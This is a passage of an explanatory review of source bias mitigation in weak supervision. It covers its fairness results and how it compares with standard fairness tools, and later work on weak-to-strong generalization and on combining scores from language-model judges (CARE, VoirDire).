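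The changes are small on the face photographs. Shin and colleagues explain that the sources are pretrained models without serious bias, so there is little to correct. CelebA's parity gap hardly changes, but it was already slightly smaller than the gap in the true labels, so there was no reason to reduce it. The equal opportunity gap is more informative for CelebA, and it fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

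The UTKFace results deserve attention despite the small gains because it is the only dataset where the true labels are distributed almost equally between the groups, as SBM assumes. Linear and Sinkhorn transport both improved every measure. Sinkhorn reduced the parity gap to 0.130 and the equal opportunity gap to 0.041, compared with 0.133 and 0.056 for a model trained on the true labels. There was little unfairness to remove, but SBM removed about as much as training on the true labels would have.

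### Comparison with standard fairness methods

A developer could also leave the votes unchanged and apply a fairness method designed for ordinary supervised learning. Shin and colleagues tried three from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn. Correlation removal removes the linear relationship between the features and the group before training. Constrained training, which the toolkit calls exponentiated gradient, penalizes unfairness during training. Threshold adjustment sets a separate cutoff for each group after training, so, unlike SBM, it needs to know the group of every person the model is used on.

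If demographic parity is all that matters, methods such as threshold adjustment usually beat SBM. On HateXplain, threshold adjustment alone reduced the parity gap to 0.005, compared with 0.072 for SBM alone, but accuracy fell from 0.584 to 0.539. Applying threshold adjustment after SBM gave a gap of 0.002 and an accuracy of 0.607. This is the best argument for SBM in this comparison, because the developer gets about the same parity while losing much less accuracy.

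The size of this advantage varies. On Adult, the Sinkhorn version of SBM raised the accuracy of constrained training from 0.582 to 0.687 and the parity gap from 0.002 to 0.011. On CelebA, SBM added only half a percentage point to the accuracy after threshold adjustment. On Bank Marketing, every standard method applied to the uncorrected pipeline achieved an accuracy of about 0.89 by predicting "no" for almost everyone, with an F1 of 0.070 or less. After SBM without transport, threshold adjustment kept F1 at 0.547 and reduced the parity gap to 0.031, but it raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.064 to 0.208. Young clients subscribe more often than older ones, so forcing equal rates of positive predictions treated the actual subscribers in the two groups less equally.

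Methods that aim directly at equal opportunity often failed. After Sinkhorn SBM on HateXplain, threshold adjustment for equal opportunity raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.037 to 0.182. Shin and colleagues attribute this to noise in the training labels. Their explanation is plausible because the method is meant to treat the groups equally among examples with a positive pseudolabel, and many of those examples are not true positives. A developer therefore can't count on a standard tool to reduce the remaining gap after SBM.

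### Uses beyond fairness

If a source is less accurate in one part of the data, copying its votes from a part where it is more accurate might help, even when the parts are unrelated to demographic groups. Shin and colleagues tested this on datasets from WRENCH, a weak supervision benchmark that contains no group labels. They found groups automatically with Domino, which searches for regions of the data where a model makes many errors. Domino normally needs true labels, so they gave it the label model's pseudolabels instead.

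This substitution flags regions where a source disagrees with the combined vote, but in some of those regions the source may be right and the others wrong. SBM would then replace correct votes with incorrect ones.

The results on three of the datasets are uneven:

| Dataset | Measure | No correction | No transport | Linear | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Accuracy | 0.602 | 0.732 | 0.714 | 0.678 |
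| Census | F1 | 0.512 | 0.546 | 0.471 | 0.369 |
| IMDb | Accuracy | 0.753 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| IMDb | F1 | 0.755 | 0.753 | 0.760 | 0.758 |
| Tennis | Accuracy | 0.813 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.798 |
| Tennis | F1 | 0.763 | 0.747 | 0.799 | 0.747 |

Accuracy rose in six of the nine combinations of dataset and version, but F1 rose in only four. Each dataset had a version that improved both measures, but on Census it was the version without transport, and on Tennis it was the one with linear transport. Choosing the best version again requires true labels.

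The abstract reports the best results to date on five of ten WRENCH datasets, using an extension of SBM aimed at performance. Those results date from 2023, so they don't show which method leads now. *Stronger than You Think* (2024) argues that existing benchmarks, including WRENCH, often rely on simplistic tasks and poorly written labeling functions, so their results may not carry over to real use. On existing benchmarks, a model trained on hand-labeled examples often overtook weak supervision with fewer than 200 labels. On a new set of more realistic tasks, it often needed around 1,000. A top result on WRENCH therefore shows that a method beat other weak supervision methods, which is a lower bar than beating a model trained on a small set of carefully hand-labeled examples.

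In the last experiment, the sources were prompts. In an existing technique called AMA, a language model answers several differently worded prompts for the same question, and weak supervision combines the answers. Shin and colleagues used another automatic method to find groups of questions on which a prompt did badly, and applied SBM to each prompt's answers.

Sala and his coauthors describe the gains as modest, but even that overstates them. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 75.1% without SBM and between 74.7% and 75.5% with it. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it rose from 60.8% to at most 61.6%. The largest gain was on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, where the Sinkhorn version scored 78.8%, compared with 76.0% without SBM. That test has 104 questions, so the gain is three more correct answers. The other two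 versions of SBM gave five and six fewer correct answers than the baseline.

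## What happens when biased supervisors train or judge other models

The 2023 paper trains small classifiers on pseudolabels. Developers also use imperfect models to train stronger models and grade their answers, which raises the same worry about group bias on a larger scale. The 2023 paper does not discuss this kind of training or AI alignment. The connection comes from later papers, several by Sala's group.

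Collin Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong generalization in 2023. They wanted to study how people could supervise future AI systems more capable than themselves. They had a small model (the teacher) label data, then trained a larger model (the student) on those labels. The student often outperformed the teacher, even though the labels contained the teacher's mistakes. If a student can surpass its teacher overall, it might also avoid the teacher's bias against a group.

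### Which mistakes a student copies

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, trace the student's gain to examples that contain both an easy pattern, which either model can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. The teacher labels these examples reliably because they contain the easy pattern, so the student can learn from them what the hard pattern means. It can then classify examples that contain only the hard pattern, where the teacher is unreliable. In the researchers' artificial data, adding more examples with both patterns greatly improved the student but barely affected the teacher. The researchers study weak supervision as one of two settings, with the label model as the teacher.

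Suppose a lender's rule uses only credit history, while the student model also has data on rent payments. Applicants with both a long credit history and regular rent payments are the overlap. The student can learn from them that regular rent payments predict repayment, and apply this to recent immigrants with no credit history. Whether it does depends on the kind of mistakes the rule makes about immigrants.

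A student model can average out random mistakes in its labels. If the rule is right 57% of the time and errs at random, 1,000 similar immigrants who would repay get about 570 yes labels and 430 no labels. A student that learns the more common label is right about all of them. But if the rule rejects 80% of these applicants because their credit history is short, the student learns to reject people with a short credit history.

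The 2023 paper's distance model allows only random errors, so a flexible enough student model, given each person's group, could in principle recover the true labels from enough votes. Real credit thresholds and word lists also make systematic errors, which more data does not remove.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, prove a related result for linear regression. The student inherits all of the teacher's error in the directions of the data that it learns, and filters out most of it in the other directions. If the teacher cannot represent something that matters for the task and the student can, the student does worse than if it had trained on true labels, even with unlimited data.

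### Whether a student becomes fairer than its teacher

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested fairness on the Adult census data. Their teacher was Pythia 14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and their student was Pythia 410M. They fine-tuned the teacher on true labels, then fine-tuned the student on separate data that the teacher had labeled. They measured the demographic parity gap between men and women.

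With ordinary training, the student was about as unfair as the teacher. The researchers then trained the teacher with a fairness regularizer, which penalizes predictions that vary with a person's sex. Both models became fairer, but the student was still no fairer than its teacher. The student became fairer than the teacher only when they used the regularizer for both models. These fairness results generally held for other pairs of models with up to a billion parameters.

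The researchers report gains of up to 3 percentage points, which is small in absolute terms. They equate this to a 60% reduction in unfairness, so the original gap must have been about 5 points. Accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%.

The condition with only a regularized teacher is the closest to SBM, because it changes only the labels the student trains on. Its results suggest that fairer labels produce a fairer student, but that the student adds no further improvement. The evidence comes from one dataset and from models that are tiny by current standards, so it may not hold for large ones.

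### When the mix of groups changes

Some bias comes from training data in which one group is rare. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the training photographs show a waterbird over water or a landbird over land. A model can do well on these by relying on the background, and then fail on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, vary the minority's share in both the labeled data that trains the teacher and the unlabeled data that the teacher labels for the student. They prove, for a regression model, that the student outperforms its teacher if the two shares are equal and there is enough unlabeled data. If the shares differ, the student can do worse than the teacher even with unlimited unlabeled data.

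The result is simplest when unlabeled data is plentiful and the two models represent group membership in completely different ways. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

teacher: p + (t − ℓ)²S

student: 1 + (u − ℓ)²S.

Here t is the minority's share of the test data, and S measures how far apart the groups are in the teacher's features, relative to the spread within each group. p is one plus the number of group-related features the teacher uses, so it is at least 2.

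Suppose p = 2, S = 20, ℓ = 0.4 and t = 0.5. The teacher's error is 2.2. If the unlabeled data has the same 40% minority share, the student's error is 1. If its minority share is only 10%, the student's error is 2.8, which is worse than the teacher's.

This happens because the student cannot represent the feature the teacher uses to tell the groups apart, so it learns only the average effect of the teacher's mistakes about that feature. The effect averages out when the unlabeled data has the same mix of groups as the teacher's training data, but it grows as the mix shifts in either direction. Making the unlabeled data more balanced can therefore hurt if the teacher learned from unbalanced data.

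Experiments with pretrained image models on four datasets mostly agree. They measured the student's advantage over the teacher in accuracy on the worst-served group. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, adding minority examples to the unlabeled data increased this advantage in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset and model pair. When the teacher had trained on unbalanced data, balancing the unlabeled data reduced it in 22 of 30.

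Liu and colleagues also analyze the gap between the student's errors on the two groups. If the teacher and student represent group membership very differently, this gap does not depend on the imbalance in the teacher's data and disappears with enough unlabeled data. If they represent it similarly, the imbalance affects the gap. That might be why the two Pythia models, which come from the same family, were about equally unfair, but Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test pairs from different families.

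The theory covers only teachers that would make no mistakes with unlimited labeled data. A fixed rule that misjudges immigrants does not improve with data, so the theory gives no reason to expect a student to overcome the rule's bias.

As a remedy, the researchers train the student a second time on only the examples it is most confident about. They also replace the usual training loss with one that penalizes the student less for confidently disagreeing with a label, since the teacher's label may be wrong. These changes improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose by an average of 21% on Waterbirds, 4% on a set of face photographs and 8% on pictures of cats and dogs.

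Unlike SBM, the remedy requires no group labels for the training data. But when the teacher is biased and the unlabeled data is balanced, it works partly by discarding minority-group examples. The examples the student is confident about come almost entirely from the majority group, where the teacher's labels are nearly always right. Training on them can raise accuracy for everyone, but this approach would seem poorly suited to helping a group whose members differ from the majority in ways that matter for the task.

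Neither Pawelczyk and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested SBM. Applying it to their setups would not be straightforward, because SBM needs several sources to compare, and both studies use a single teacher. A developer would need several teachers, or some true labels to measure the single teacher's accuracy in each group.

### Biases that judges share

Developers who use language models as judges often have several models score an answer and then combine the scores, much as a label model combines votes. But if all the models overrate long answers, they will all give a long, mediocre answer a high score, and combining the scores will not correct the mistake.

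*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Sala's group, models the judges' scores as the result of true quality and hidden confounders, such as length or style, that influence many judges at once. The method starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how closely two judges are related after accounting for all the others. It splits this matrix into a part with few nonzero entries, which captures direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, which a few hidden factors account for.

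CARE must then identify which hidden factor is quality. The version for continuous scores, CARE-SVD, picks the factor behind the strongest shared variation. This needs no labels, but it fails if the judges agree more about length than about quality. The researchers suggest using a small set of human ratings when that seems likely. A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no labels and preferences by dividing the judges into three groups whose errors are independent given the hidden factors.

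CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with continuous scores. On one of them, UltraFeedback, it reduced error by 26.8% compared with majority voting, which is the paper's headline figure, but by only about 8% compared with the best alternative. On five of the other six datasets, one version of CARE had the best accuracy, but the choice of version matters. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, CARE-Tensor was right 69.5% of the time, majority voting 62.6%, and CARE-SVD 54.3%.

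These tests also included a standard label model from weak supervision, which does not account for shared confounders. On PKU-BETTER, another preference dataset, it was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a majority vote and 77.9% for CARE-Tensor. Estimating reliability from agreement can therefore give worse results than a majority vote, plausibly because of shared biases.

### Why agreement is not enough

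Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that judges' scores alone cannot always show which factor shared by several judges is quality. Suppose two judges' scores follow quality and two other judges' scores follow length. The scores within each pair agree, and they are unrelated to the other pair's scores. The data would look the same if the pairs swapped roles, so having the judges score more answers would not show which pair follows quality.

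The theorem makes this precise for scores of the form x = uq + vc, where q is quality, c is a distraction, and the two are independent and follow the same bell curve. The perpendicular directions u and v give each judge's sensitivity to quality and to the distraction. Rotating u and v together leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged, so the scores do not determine u. This is consistent with CARE, which adds the assumption that quality is the stronger factor, though the scores cannot confirm that assumption.

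VoirDire, named after the questioning of prospective jurors, gets the missing information by editing the inputs. An edit might add formatting, remove redundant words or swap the order of two answers, while leaving quality unchanged. The same judges score both versions, and any consistent shift in their scores must come from the edited feature.

For example, suppose three judges give an answer 6, 6 and 5 points, and give a padded version 8, 8 and 5. The shift is Δ = (2, 2, 0). VoirDire averages the products ΔΔᵀ over many such pairs to get a matrix G, and then adjusts every set of scores x:

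x̃ = x − αGx / λ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. If every edit produced the shift above, α = 0.5 would turn the scores (8, 8, 5) into (4, 4, 5), and α = 1 would turn them into (0, 0, 5). The full correction removes everything the first two judges have in common, including anything they both get right about quality. VoirDire finally weights the judges so that the combined score varies a lot between answers but little between an answer and its edited version.

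Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small judges. On 11 of the datasets, it beat every existing method they compared it with. On Yelp reviews, it reduced the average error in predicting star ratings to 0.508, which is 26.8% lower than CARE's 0.694. The CARE paper happens to report the same percentage for a different comparison. The largest accuracy gain was 5.3 percentage points, on RewardBench 2, where judges pick the better of two answers. The average gains were smaller, with error falling by 7.4% on the six scoring datasets and accuracy rising by 2.2 points on the other six.

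The exception was CivilComments, where CARE was right on 74.7% of comments and VoirDire on 73.9%. SBM also did poorly on this dataset, but the tests are not comparable because Shin and Sala used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. They chose the settings that worked best on validation data, which for CivilComments was α = 0. With that setting, VoirDire left the scores unchanged and only reweighted the judges.

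VoirDire's advantage over CARE comes partly from true labels, which are needed to choose among the edits, though not to make them. For each dataset, the researchers selected a few kinds of edit from 12 to 53 candidates, using labeled validation data that made up 10 or 15% of the dataset (about 500 reviews for Yelp). The main comparison includes no method that just fits the judges' weights to those labels, so it does not show how much the edits add for a developer who already has such labels.

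A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that the edits work. When another model rewrote answers with richer formatting, the combined score on a ten-point scale moved by an average of 0.30 points under VoirDire, 0.42 under CARE and 0.92 under majority voting. Editing for one kind of formatting also reduced sensitivity to other kinds, so a developer does not need to anticipate every distraction.

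### What this means for source bias mitigation

SBM and VoirDire both estimate how a source would have voted if something irrelevant had been different. SBM uses the source's vote on a matched person, so a bad match can make the estimate wrong. VoirDire edits the example and has the judges score it again, but the edit may also change the quality of the answer.

Editing suits text. A developer could replace "black" in a comment with "tall" and see whether a word list still votes "toxic". The choice of edit matters because the race word list that caused problems in the 2023 experiments contains both "black" and "white", so swapping one for the other would reveal nothing. Editing census records is much harder, because a person's sex may also have affected the job and income on record.

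VoirDire's theorem covers continuous scores, so it does not apply directly to the yes-or-no votes in SBM. But SBM's first step uses agreement between sources to estimate which group each one labels less accurately, and a distraction the sources share can make it pick the wrong group.

Suppose three sources are each right 80% of the time in group 0 and err independently. In group 1, this holds for half the examples. On the other half, all three follow the same irrelevant cue, which is right half the time, so their true accuracy in group 1 is 65%. The triplet method estimates it at about 91% because the sources agree so often in that group. For group 0, it correctly estimates 80%.

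SBM would misidentify group 0 as the group with the less accurate votes and replace those votes with votes cast on group 1, which are actually less accurate. The mistake would not be detectable from the votes alone, but about 100 hand-labeled examples from each group would almost always be enough to show which group the sources label less accurately.
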